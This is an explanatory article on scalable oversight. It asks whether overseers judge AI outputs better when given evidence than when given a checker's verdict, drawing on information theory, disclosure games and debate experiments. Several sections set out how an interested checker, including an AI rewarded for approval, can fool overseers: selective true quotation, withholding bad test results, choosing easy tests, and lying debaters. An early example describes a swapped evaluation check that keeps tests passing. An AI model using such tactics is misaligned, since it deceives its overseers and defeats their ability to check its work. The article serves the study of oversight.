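# Why oversight that supplies evidence can outperform oversight that issues verdicts

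## What an overseer can be given

Overseeing an AI system means judging whether its output is acceptable. The overseer may be a user reading a chatbot's answer, a paid rater whose scores feed into training, or a second AI model that screens the first one's output. Overseers usually see the output but little of the evidence behind it. For example, they may get a summary without the article, or a program with only a note that the tests pass.

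The gap grows as people delegate longer tasks. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own, produce more than three days of research output for every day of human work. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, explain that when a user delegates such work, the agent makes decisions the user never sees, and the evidence about them is scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files. In one of their examples, a program should count an answer as correct only if it matches a reference exactly, but someone has replaced that test with a looser one that checks for similar meaning. The existing software tests still pass and the program still produces a score, but the score no longer measures exact matches.

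Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising AI systems on work that the overseer cannot fully evaluate alone. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two standard versions of the problem. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues asked how to make good use of limited human oversight in training. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues described the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The 2026 paper reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, so what researchers know about them comes mostly from theory and experiments.

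An overseer who cannot judge an output alone can turn to a checker, a person or model that inspects the output and reports back. The checker may supply evidence, which is material that bears on a claim and that the overseer can inspect without taking the checker's word for it, such as a passage from the source, a failing test or a counterexample. Or it may supply a verdict, which is its conclusion about the claim or output, given as a label, score or ranking. An explanation is the checker's stated reasons for a verdict, and it may or may not contain evidence.

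Four procedures for getting help to an overseer recur in the literature. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), two AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge, the usual name for the overseer in an experiment. In consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced as a baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions it. In critique, the subject of Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, a model points out flaws in an answer in ordinary language. In recursive reward modelling, which Leike, Krueger and colleagues set out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), people train AI assistants that help them evaluate the next, more capable AI, and then repeat the step. (A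 reward model learns to predict evaluators' judgements, and developers use its scores to train another model.)

The same oversight procedure can give an overseer very different things. A debater can quote the source or make claims about it without quoting it. The assistants that Leike and colleagues imagine might look up background information, summarise a large amount of data, or solve a sub-problem and return the answer.

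### Six ways to report one error

The RAGTruth dataset (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) can illustrate the range of what an overseer might be given. It contains nearly 18,000 responses that language models wrote from supplied material. Human annotators marked every stretch of text that contradicted the material or had no basis in it. For question answering, the material was three retrieved passages per question.

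A user asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The system replied that the cost could not be determined from its passages, and annotators marked this reply as contradicting its source. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave the reply on its own to a language model judge, which flagged no error in three independent runs. This is unsurprising, since the reply is fluent and declines to guess, as a careful system should when information is missing. When also given the passages, the same judge flagged the reply and cited passage 1, which gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, potentially rising to $400 or $500.

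A checker that found this error could report it in at least six ways. The table lists them from rawest to most conclusive. The passages and price range are real, but the wording of the other reports is invented.

| Form of help | What the overseer would receive |
|---|---|
| The whole source | All three passages |
| A selected excerpt | The words in passage 1 that give the price range |
| A specific objection | "The reply denies that the passages give a cost. Look for a price per square foot in passage 1." |
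| An explanation | "The reply is wrong because it overlooks relevant pricing information." |
| A label | "Contradicts its source" |
| A label with a confidence score | "Contradicts its source, 90%" |

The passages and the excerpt are evidence, while the label is a verdict, with or without its percentage. An objection or an explanation supplies evidence only to the extent that the overseer can trace it to something they can inspect.

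An overseer who has all three passages has to trust the checker for almost nothing except that these are the passages the system had. They still have to trust the passages themselves or examine them. CostHelper's *Second Floor Addition Cost*, a consumer price guide with the same contractor rates, lists a typical 1,500-square-foot addition at $225,000 to $450,000, although 1,500 square feet at $100 per square foot comes to $150,000. A reader who has the page can catch this discrepancy. Reading the whole source takes little time when it is three passages, but prohibitively long when it is the records of an agent that has worked for days.

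A selected excerpt saves the overseer from reading the whole source, but someone has already judged which part matters. The same price guide also lists a rate of $70 to $150 per square foot for owners who do part of the work themselves. A checker that quoted only the contractor rates would be accurate but would mislead an owner with a small budget and some building experience. So the overseer has to trust that the quoted words are genuine and that nothing left out would change their meaning.

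Software can handle the first of these. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges answered questions about a story they had not read, with help from debaters who had read it, a situation known as an information asymmetry. The platform certified each quotation as verbatim, so the judge could rely on the wording. But the debaters chose the quotations, and together they could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story in each round. Certification still matters, because without it the debate may never reach the facts. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, told their fact-checkers that quoted text was certain to come from the webpage, but that "this evidence might still be untrustworthy, insufficient, or irrelevant".

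Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, tested how true statements can mislead. They gave 12 model configurations six facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse, and asked for a summary, once neutrally and once on behalf of an institution with an aim such as raising enrolment. Given the aim, the models seldom dropped adverse facts, but they moved favourable facts forward and chose more flattering language, such as "just $8,900" for a maximum of $8,900. The small effect on omission offers limited reassurance, because six facts fit easily into a summary, whereas a debater who can quote only about 0.9% of a story in each round has to leave most of it out. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) concludes that an oversight procedure may verify the right proposition and still lead the overseer to an interpretation that the AI chose.

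A specific objection identifies a fault that the overseer can test for. Saunders and colleagues distinguish this from the yes-or-no question of whether an answer has any flaw. In one of their artificial tasks, adding two six-digit numbers, a critic has to name a wrong digit and give its correct value, which leaves the overseer much less to check than a complaint that doesn't locate the error. More generally, they argue that verifying a bug is easier than finding one. In the second-floor case, the overseer can open passage 1 and look. Without access to passage 1, though, the objection is little more useful than a label. The overseer also has to trust that the checker raised the objection that matters. Even then, an objection is weak evidence until the overseer tests it, because the critique models in Saunders and colleagues' study had to produce one even for a perfect answer.

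Explanations are harder to classify, because only some give an overseer something to check. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, stress that a model's explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, so an overseer cannot treat it as a record of the reasoning. They ask instead whether the overseer can check its content. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, had already argued that explanations help a decision-maker only to the extent that they make the answer verifiable. If an AI says a maze has a way through and highlights the path, anyone can check the answer by tracing the path. If it says a review is positive and highlights the words that influenced it most, the reader learns what influenced the AI but still has to judge whether the review is positive. The explanation "It overlooks relevant pricing information"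 is more like the highlighted words, because an overseer without the passages can judge only whether it sounds right. An explanation that quoted the price range would also give the overseer an excerpt from those passages.

An overseer who receives only a label has to trust the checker's competence, its honesty and its standard for what counts as an error. RAGTruth's annotators marked details as errors if the passages did not support them, even if the details might be true, because the systems under study were supposed to stick to their passages. Someone who saw only the mark could easily think it meant the detail was false. Careful people can also disagree even when they have the source. Niu and colleagues had two annotators label each RAGTruth response independently, and the two disagreed on about one response in twelve.

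A confidence score is a further verdict, about the checker's own reliability, and its value depends on how the checker produces it. Jain and colleagues sampled their fact-checking model 50 times on each sentence and took the share of usable samples that agreed with the most common rating. This share tracked accuracy fairly well over their whole dataset. But the same method would give 100% confidence to the "no fault" verdict from the judge that saw only the second-floor reply, because all three of its runs agreed, and their agreement can't make up for a passage that none of them had. Other scoring methods barely distinguish one case from another. When Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, had a model score 180 attempts at computer tasks from 0 to 1, 139 of the scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55. An overseer can still use such scores to rank attempts, but can't learn from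 them what the model examined.

### The claim, and what would test it

The claim to be tested is that an overseer who receives the relevant evidence will decide correctly more often than one who receives a checker's verdict on it.

People often support this claim with experiments that compare overseers who get evidence with overseers who get nothing. If those with evidence do better, that shows the evidence helped, but not whether a verdict would have helped as much. The second-floor case compares a judge with the passages to a judge without them, and the other measurements by Kumar and colleagues mostly vary the judge's access to its source in the same way. In the second-floor case, a verdict probably would have worked just as well, because an overseer who read "contradicts its source" and believed it would also have rejected the reply.

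To compare evidence with verdicts, an experimenter has to give some overseers the evidence from a checker's work and others the conclusion from the same work. The cases must include some where the checker is wrong. When the checker is right, an overseer who trusts its label gets the right answer without effort, while one given the passages may misread them. Suppose instead that the checker read the passages, missed the price and reported no fault. An overseer who believed the label would repeat the mistake, but one given the passages could still find the price. Accepting AI advice when it is wrong is called over-reliance, and any advantage of evidence over verdicts should appear mostly in these cases. The overall result will depend on how often the checker errs and how often overseers can notice.

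Jain and colleagues made both comparisons in one experiment, with their raters split into ten groups. One group worked unaided, and the others saw various combinations of the same assistant's search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, judgements and confidence. Some groups saw a judgement without any evidence, and others saw a judgement along with evidence. The difference matters because a verdict might do harm when it replaces evidence but be harmless, or even useful, when it is added to evidence.

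The clearest result against the claim would be overseers doing as well or better with verdicts than with evidence, in the same time and on the same cases, including those the checker gets wrong. Another would be the checker alone regularly beating an overseer who has its evidence, since adopting the verdict would then be better, at least where the checker is honest. The claim also assumes that overseers act on the evidence they are given. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gives reason to doubt this for AI judges. Its experiments used claims with substantial evidence on both sides, on which a judge had nevertheless ruled one way. In one condition, the judge had to list the evidence for and against each claim before ruling with the list in view. On most of these claims, it wrote down the counterevidence in its own words and ruled against it in the same exchange.

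## Why evidence can carry more than a verdict

A checker works out its verdict from evidence, so anything an overseer could learn from the verdict is already in the evidence. An overseer who reasons perfectly therefore does at least as well, on average, with the evidence as with the verdict alone. Two theorems make this precise, but they rest on assumptions that often fail in real oversight.

### What processing does to information

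The data-processing inequality concerns a chain: the truth about an output (say, whether it is acceptable), the evidence, and the verdict. The evidence depends on the truth, and the checker computes the verdict from the evidence alone, perhaps with some randomness. Information theorists measure how much two things reveal about each other by their mutual information, which is the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. They count it in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Writing I for mutual information, the inequality is:

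I(truth; verdict) ≤ I(truth; evidence)

A verdict is as informative as the evidence behind it only if it preserves everything in that evidence that bears on the truth. A skilled checker may learn more from a document than an unskilled checker, but neither can extract information the document doesn't contain.

More bits don't guarantee better decisions, since some of the information may not affect what the overseer does. The statistician David Blackwell addressed decisions directly in a theorem he published in 1951 and extended in 1953. He compared "experiments", meaning any sources of signals whose probabilities depend on some unknown fact. One experiment is a garbling of another if someone could produce its signals by applying a fixed rule, possibly a random one, to the other's signals without consulting the unknown fact again. A verdict is a garbling of the evidence behind it because the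 checker applies such a rule to the evidence.

*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the theorem as three conditions that always hold or fail together. For a verdict and some evidence, they are:

- The verdict is a garbling of the evidence.
- Any strategy that an overseer could follow with the verdict is also open to them with the evidence.
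- Every Bayesian overseer (one who updates beliefs by the rules of probability and then picks the action with the best expected result) does at least as well with the evidence, whatever they believed beforehand and whatever their mistakes cost.

Garbling the evidence never helps, because an overseer who has the evidence could always run the checker's procedure on it and act on the resulting verdict. This holds even if the overseer doesn't start from one definite set of probabilities. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) ranks experiments without fixing a single prior, and evidence still ranks at least as high as any garbling of it.

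The converse matters more for oversight, though *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) notes that it is much harder to prove. If the verdict is not a garbling of what the overseer sees, the verdict would serve the overseer strictly better for some decision and some set of prior beliefs, as the proof in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) shows. This can happen whenever a checker bases its verdict on more than it hands over, for instance if it reads three passages and quotes one. So the theorem implies that a whole source is at least as useful as a verdict on that source, but not that an excerpt is at least as useful as a verdict on the whole source. In many such cases, neither the excerpt nor the verdict is better for every decision.

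Applied to oversight, the argument needs several things to be true:

- The checker used nothing beyond the evidence that the overseer receives. Expertise counts as something beyond it. A pharmacist who warns that two drugs are dangerous together is drawing on knowledge that isn't in the patient's chart.
- The overseer knows how likely the evidence would be if the output were right and if it were wrong, and draws the correct conclusion. Reading costs no time or attention.
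- Nobody chooses the evidence in order to influence the decision. Blackwell's theorem is about a single decision-maker, with no second player who has aims of their own.
- Averages are what matter. In a particular case, good evidence can point the wrong way while a sloppy verdict happens to be right.

### A worked example

A constructed example illustrates how much the evidence might be worth. An overseer has to decide whether a claim is true or false, and both are equally likely at the outset. Using only their own knowledge, they would be right 70% of the time. A checker consults a source and reports which answer the source supports. In half the cases the source is strong and supports the right answer 95% of the time. In the other half it is weak and does so 65% of the time. The source's errors are independent of the overseer's.

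An overseer who gets only the verdict can't tell strong sources from weak ones. The verdict is right 80% of the time overall, compared with 70% for the overseer alone, so their best policy is to follow it every time and score 80%.

If the overseer can see how strong the source is, they follow it when it is strong and are right 95% of the time. When it is weak, they rely on their own knowledge, which is right 70% of the time, compared with 65% for the source. Their overall accuracy is the average of 95% and 70%, or 82.5%.

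The whole gain comes from disagreements over weak sources. Of 2,000 cases, 1,000 have a weak source. In 245 of those, the overseer is right and the source is wrong, and in 195 the source is right and the overseer is wrong. The overseer therefore makes 50 more correct decisions by siding with their own view than by following the source, which is 2.5% of the 2,000 cases. The difference looks larger in bits, since the evidence contains about 0.39 bits of information about the truth and the verdict about 0.28.

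The size of the gain depends heavily on how much the overseer already knows:

| Overseer's accuracy alone | With the bare verdict | With the evidence | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 70% | 80% | 82.5% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 80% | 87.5% | 7.5 |
| 90% | 90% | 92.5% | 2.5 |

An overseer who is right only 60% of the time gains nothing from seeing evidence instead of a verdict, because even a weak checker is more reliable than their own judgment, so they would follow it either way. The gain is largest when the overseer is about as good as the checker. This is a difficulty for scalable oversight, which is meant for overseers who know less than the AI.

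For other decisions, evidence can help even an overseer who knows nothing about the subject. Suppose this overseer must be at least 90% sure before approving a claim. A bare verdict leaves them at most 80% sure, so they can never approve anything. If they can see how strong the source is, they can approve any claim that a strong source supports. Blackwell's theorem covers every possible decision, including those where evidence is worthless and those where it is essential.

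#### When a confidence score is enough

A checker could also report 95% confidence in its verdict when the source is strong and 65% when it is weak. If these figures are calibrated, meaning that verdicts given with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time, the overseer can act exactly as they would after seeing the source's strength, and they again score 82.5%.

So the theorems give a reason to prefer evidence to a number only when the number discards information, and a well-chosen number may discard none. Milgrom (1981) proved in *Good News and Bad News* that a single number can replace a signal without loss if any two signals either mean the same or can be ranked by how favourable they are. Any two signals about a yes-or-no question meet that condition.

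The overseer can't tell from a checker's confidence score alone whether the score is calibrated or honest. The score also can't replace the evidence if the overseer knows something that would change how to read that evidence. Suppose a program writes 4 December as "4/12". A checker that doesn't know whether the client is British or American might honestly report 50% confidence that the output is acceptable, which is useless. An overseer who sees the date and knows that the client is British can be certain that the output is acceptable. The evidence is far more useful here than a perfectly calibrated verdict, because the overseer can combine it with knowledge that the checker lacked.

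#### When the overseer misreads

The 2.5-point advantage in the example is also fragile. The overseer might sometimes misread a strong source and conclude the opposite of what it supports, which turns a 95% chance of being right into a 5% chance. If this happens in a fraction m of the strong cases, the overseer's score is 82.5 − 45m percent, which falls below the bare verdict's 80% once m exceeds about 5.6%. That is not a high error rate for a person reading quickly. Even RAGTruth's annotators disagreed with each other more often than that, though disagreement isn't quite the same as misreading.

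Other mistakes reduce accuracy less. An overseer who mistakes a strong source for a weak one relies on their own knowledge and is still right 70% of the time, so the verdict does better only if they make this mistake in more than 20% of strong cases. If they instead mistake every weak source for a strong one, they always follow the source and are right 80% of the time, the same as with the verdict.

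### When the checker wants a particular answer

The checker in the example has no stake in the outcome, but many suppliers of information do. An AI system might too, for instance if its training rewarded it for getting work approved. The key question is then whether the overseer can verify its reports. Economists have studied the two possibilities separately since the early 1980s. In models of verifiable disclosure, as *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes them, people can withhold information but can't lie. In models of cheap talk, they can send any message without penalty, and the receiver can't check it.

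A bare verdict from a checker with a stake in the outcome is cheap talk. In the simplest case, the checker wants the overseer to accept every output, so it calls every output acceptable, and an overseer who knows this learns nothing from the verdict. If the two sides' interests partly overlap, some information can get through, but imprecisely. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval contains the truth.

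Suppose that an output's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The overseer wants to score it accurately, while the checker wants a score 10 points above the truth. Exact reports can't work, because the checker would add 10 if the overseer believed them, an overseer who expected this would subtract 10, and so on. But two coarse reports can work, with "low" meaning 0 to 30 and "high" meaning 30 to 100. The overseer responds with the midpoint of the reported range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". If the true quality is 25, the checker wants a score of 35, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully reports "low". If the true quality is 35, it wants 45, which is closer to 65, so it truthfully reports "high". Neither side has a reason to deviate, but the overseer can't tell 35 from 95. If the checker wanted 25 or more extra points, the overseer would learn nothing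 from its reports.

Sobel and Crawford also showed that, under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. An overseer who gets only a verdict therefore depends on how closely the checker's aims match their own, and they may know little about the checker's aims.

### How silence can force disclosure

Verifiable evidence changes the result. Milgrom imagined a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. The salesman can conceal any of them but can't misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can watch a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising. His commission rises with the quantity the buyer purchases, so he always wants the buyer to think the product is better than it is. Milgrom proved that in equilibrium, when each side is responding as well as it can to the other, the salesman discloses everything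 relevant. Milgrom credited essentially the same argument to Sanford Grossman, who published his version in a 1981 article on warranties.

Economists call the process unravelling. Suppose a checker has tested a program and knows its score, which is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100. The checker wants the overseer to rate the program as highly as possible. It can show the score or stay silent, but it can't fake it. The overseer rates the program at the score they expect it to have.

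1. Suppose at first that the checker always stays silent. The overseer rates every program at the average, 60.
2. A checker with a score of 80 or 100 would do better by showing it, so it does.
3. The overseer now realises that silence means 20, 40 or 60, and rates silent cases at 40.
4. A checker with a score of 60 now does better by showing it. Silence then means 20 or 40, and the rating for silence falls to 30.
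5. A checker with a score of 40 shows it too. Only 20 remains, and the overseer correctly reads silence as 20.

Milgrom's own proof is shorter. The salesman can always show everything, so in equilibrium the buyer's estimate is never lower than it would be under full disclosure. But a rational buyer's estimates must be right on average, so they can never be higher either, because there are no underestimates to offset the overestimates. The buyer therefore always ends up with the estimate that the full data would have given.

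The checker in these tests has no incentive to be accurate, yet the overseer learns everything because the checker can show real scores. If it could give only an unverifiable rating, it would report 100 every time, and the rating would be uninformative. This is a stronger case for evidence than Blackwell's theorem gives. Computer scientists use a related idea in interactive proofs, where a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust.

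### Why suppliers still withhold

Unravelling occurs only if the overseer knows that the checker has evidence. In practice the checker may have no evidence, and it usually can't prove that it has none. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), Dye studied this situation in 1985, and unravelling fails in his model and several later ones.

Suppose that half the time nobody ran the tests, so the checker has no score, and the overseer can't tell when this has happened. Out of 100 programs, 50 have no score and an average quality of 60, 10 have a score of 20, and 10 have a score of 40. If the checker stays silent about all 70, their average quality is about 51. A checker with a score of 20 or 40 gets a higher rating by staying silent, while one with a 60 gets a higher rating by showing it, so the process stops there. Even an overseer who makes no mistakes can't tell a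 program that failed most of its tests from one that nobody tested. A log showing which tests had been run would restore the original argument.

Milgrom acknowledged that his result rests on a strong assumption. In effect, the buyer can verify both the product data and the statement "I have reported everything I know". This assumption is hard to meet when overseeing an AI agent, whose records may run to thousands of pages.

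*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) also recounts that when disclosure is costly, suppliers withhold evidence that falls below some threshold. In the paper's own model, which concerns the age of information, suppliers who face a certification cost certify fresh observations and let sufficiently stale ones blend in with the rest.

Unravelling works in small steps, because each slightly better score earns a slightly better rating. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) examines what happens when the receiver has only a few actions to choose from, which is common in oversight, since overseers often just accept or reject. Suppose an overseer accepts any program that they expect to score at least 50. If the checker never discloses anything, the expected score is 60 and the overseer accepts every program, including those that score 20 and 40.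 A checker with a score of 100 has no reason to disclose it, since the overseer is already accepting its program. According to *From Design to Disclosure* (2024), unravelling requires that someone among those who stay silent strictly prefers to be told apart from the rest, which no checker does here. The overseer could fix this by rejecting every program that comes without a score. Checkers with scores of 60 or more would then disclose them, and the overseer would reject only programs that score below 50.

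Scepticism of this kind also depends on knowing what the checker wants. Silence suggests a low score if the checker wants a high rating, but a high score if it secretly wants the overseer to reject the program. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2021) finds that an adviser discloses everything when its motives are transparent, but can get away with disclosing only the evidence that suits its purpose when they are hidden.

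Finally, people may not be sceptical enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a simple laboratory game between senders with private information and receivers who had to act on it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were too trusting when senders disclosed nothing, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback. Senders seem to have anticipated this, since how much they withheld was closely related to what they believed receivers would do, and those beliefs were accurate on average.

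In the testing example, an overseer who naively rated silence at 60 would give a 60 to programs that really scored 20 or 40. Lack of feedback is a particular worry for AI oversight, because an overseer who never finds out which outputs were faulty has little chance to learn what silence means.

### True facts that mislead

A checker that shows only true facts can still mislead by withholding others, as with the price guide's contractor rates.

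Suppose a program has undergone 20 tests and the overseer has time to look at five. A good program passes each test with a probability of 95%, and a bad one with a probability of 50%. If the overseer picks five tests at random and the program passed them all, that is strong evidence that the program is good, because this happens with about 77% of good programs but only 3% of bad ones, a ratio of roughly 25 to 1. If the checker picks the five instead, it can choose only passes. Those five results are still genuine, but they are almost no evidence that the program is good, because almost every good program and more than 99% of bad ones have five passes to show.

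Milgrom analysed a version of this problem in which the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman always reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer, knowing this, assumes that every omitted fact is no better than the worst one shown. This buyer isn't fooled but does lose information. An overseer who treats the checker's selection as a random sample is worse off, because they become confident without good reason. An honest verdict such as "half the tests failed" would be more useful to either of them than five genuine passes, because the checker based it on all 20 tests and it therefore isn't a garbling of the five.

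Selection can also happen earlier, when an AI decides which tests to run. Suppose 40% of its programs are sound, and the overseer approves a program only if it is more likely than not to be sound. With no test, the overseer approves nothing. The AI therefore chooses an easy test, which all sound programs pass and 60% of faulty ones pass too. A program that passes has a 53% chance of being sound, so the overseer approves it. The overseer ends up approving 76% of programs, and almost half of those approved are faulty. The AI hid no result and the overseer reasoned correctly, but a more demanding test would have let the overseer approve only the sound programs.

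### Adding a rival

One remedy is to get evidence from two suppliers who want opposite things. In the testing example, we could add a second checker that has the same scores but wants the overseer's rating to be as low as possible. Suppose the overseer is naive and gives a rating of 60 when shown no score. The first checker shows scores of 80 and 100, and the second shows scores of 20 and 40. If neither shows anything, the score really is 60, so the overseer gets every case right without considering either checker's motives.

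*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines when competition has this effect. If the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed about the relevant facts and the parties' interests, one supplier may be enough, because unravelling leads that supplier to disclose what it knows. If the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, the decision-maker can get by with less knowledge and less scepticism. In other settings competition isn't enough, and the decision-maker has to be sceptical as well. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica note that one sufficient condition from the paper is that, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants the decision-maker to know it.

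Debate between AI systems depends on much the same condition. It can fail if the rival lacks access to the evidence or doesn't understand it well enough to know what to show. It can also fail if both checkers want the overseer to accept the program, because then neither has any reason to reveal a score of 20, and the naive overseer will still rate the program at 60.

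## Debate when the judge cannot read the source

In a debate, two debaters argue for opposite decisions and supply the judge with evidence. In most debate experiments, researchers hide something from the judge, such as a picture or a story, and let the debaters reveal small parts of it.

### The pixel game

Irving and colleagues first tried the idea without language, using images of handwritten digits. Two AI players see the image, but the judge, a small image classifier, doesn't. One player names the correct digit and the other names a wrong one. They take turns uncovering one pixel at a time until the judge can see four or six. A player can't fake a pixel but can pick whichever one helps its case. The judge scores each digit on the visible pixels, and the player whose digit scores higher wins.

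With six pixels picked at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time, but when the players picked the six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The rules favored the liar, because Irving and colleagues played out all nine possible lies for each image and gave the liar the win if any of them worked.

Requiring the liar to name a digit in advance helped the honest player a great deal. A liar who has already called the digit a 9 has to choose every later pixel to fit that claim. In another version, the liar named nothing beforehand and won if the judge picked any wrong digit, and the honest player won only 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

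Most of the lies that still worked were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because players could uncover only pixels inside the pen stroke. If the image is a 5 and the liar calls it an 8, the best reply is to show a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rules didn't allow that. Quotations have a similar limit, since no single excerpt can prove that a story never mentions something.

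Irving and colleagues also played an informal version with people, in which the judge had to decide whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. The debaters could say anything but could reveal only one pixel each. Lying was extremely difficult, though they ran no formal trial. Suppose one debater says a certain spot is green. If that is false, the other can reveal the pixel and win, so not challenging the claim amounts to conceding that it is true. Evidence can therefore support a claim without being revealed, as long as the other debater could have revealed it if the claim were false.

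The digit experiment compared debate only with random pixels, so it couldn't show whether the second player was necessary. A 2026 rerun added a consultancy version, in which a single player names an answer and chooses all the evidence the judge sees. It also let the first player name whichever answer was most likely to win, true or false. Each image was divided into 36 cells, and the judge saw four. An ideal selection of cells raised the judge's accuracy on digits from about 61% to 99%, so four cells are enough in principle.

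The researchers began with a judge trained only on random cells, like the one in 2018. As the lone player searched harder for persuasive cells, the accuracy of its answers fell by 3 to 23 percentage points across six sets of images. In debate, accuracy stayed roughly level. When the lone player and the debaters were all at full strength, debate was more accurate by 5 to 23 points. However, averaging the judge's scores over random selections of cells worked almost as well, and debate never beat that by more than about 3 points.

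The researchers then trained the judge on the cells that players actually chose to show it, and debate's advantage disappeared. On digits, the judge was right about 96% of the time with a lone player and 92% with the best form of debate. When the judge could also see which digit the first player claimed, it was right about 94% of the time with either a lone player or the best debates. This fits Milgrom and Roberts's argument that a decision-maker who understands a supplier's motives well enough may need only one supplier.

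It is unclear how far this result extends beyond images. Nobody can train a human judge on thousands of examples with known answers for every kind of question an AI might address. Random evidence is also unusually helpful here, because a few random cells often suggest the right digit. Reading a few random lines from a book rarely answers a question about it.

### Reading comprehension, from no effect to a large one

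The experiments with text mostly use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) asked people who knew a passage to write one argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. Other people, who hadn't read the whole passage, then chose between the answers. The arguments didn't make them more accurate. A real debate includes replies, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but people still did about equally well with and without the arguments.

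Michael and colleagues got a different result the following year. They recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debating team, to serve as both debaters and judges. They chose questions about science fiction stories that most readers answer incorrectly after 45 seconds with the text but correctly with unlimited time. They also dropped questions that needed only a sentence or two of context, since a single quotation might have settled those. After each round, the judge stated how likely each answer was and could stop or accept a small penalty to continue.

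Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy several months after the debates began. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4 for consultancies.

According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael and colleagues pointed to three differences that could explain why debate helped in their study when it hadn't before. Their debates could run longer, their judges could ask questions, and their judges couldn't read the story at all, whereas Parrish and colleagues had let judges look at it briefly. Later work makes the third explanation the most plausible. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes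 and colleagues (2024) hid the story completely and found a large benefit from debates of only three rounds. Letting the judge ask questions made no difference to accuracy.

Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as debater and consultant, and found no significant difference between debate and consultancy. The model was poor at supplying evidence. In debates it quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations. It was also bad at deceiving human judges, who were more accurate when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%).

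Khan and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, and had it write 16 versions of each argument and submit the most persuasive. For their final test they recruited 21 human judges, who made 953 judgements on 47 questions. This table sets their results beside those of Michael and colleagues:

| Debaters or consultant | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
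| People (2023) | People | not measured | 74% | 84% | about 92% (estimate) |
| GPT-4 (2023) | People | not measured | 80% | 78% | about 92% (estimate) |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

With good debaters, human judges who saw only fragments of the story came close to the accuracy expected of people who had read all of it, but the AI judge remained well below that level.

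Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, then tested whether the benefit extended beyond QuALITY. They used nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as debater and four AI models of varying strength as judges. In three of the sets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. On those, judges did better with debate than without help, except for the weakest judge, which gained nothing. But every judge did better with the article itself than with debate.

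In the other six sets, the judge could see everything the debaters saw, and the results were mixed. On text questions, debate helped one of the two mid-strength judges and made no clear difference to the other. The weakest and strongest judges did worse with debate than when they answered alone.

### What a checked quotation guarantees

All the successful experiments with hidden texts let the debaters prove that a quotation was genuine. In Khan and colleagues' version, a debater marks the words it is quoting, and a program searches the story for an exact match. The program labels the quotation as verified if it finds a match and as unverified if it doesn't. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations. Kenton and colleagues used the same method.

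A match guarantees that the quoted words appear in the story in that order, but not that they mean what the debater claims. If a debater quotes "Only Harris could fly the ship" and the program verifies it, the story might still continue "or so Harris told everyone", or the line might belong to a character who is lying. The program also can't determine whether the quotation is relevant to the question, or whether a later passage contradicts it.

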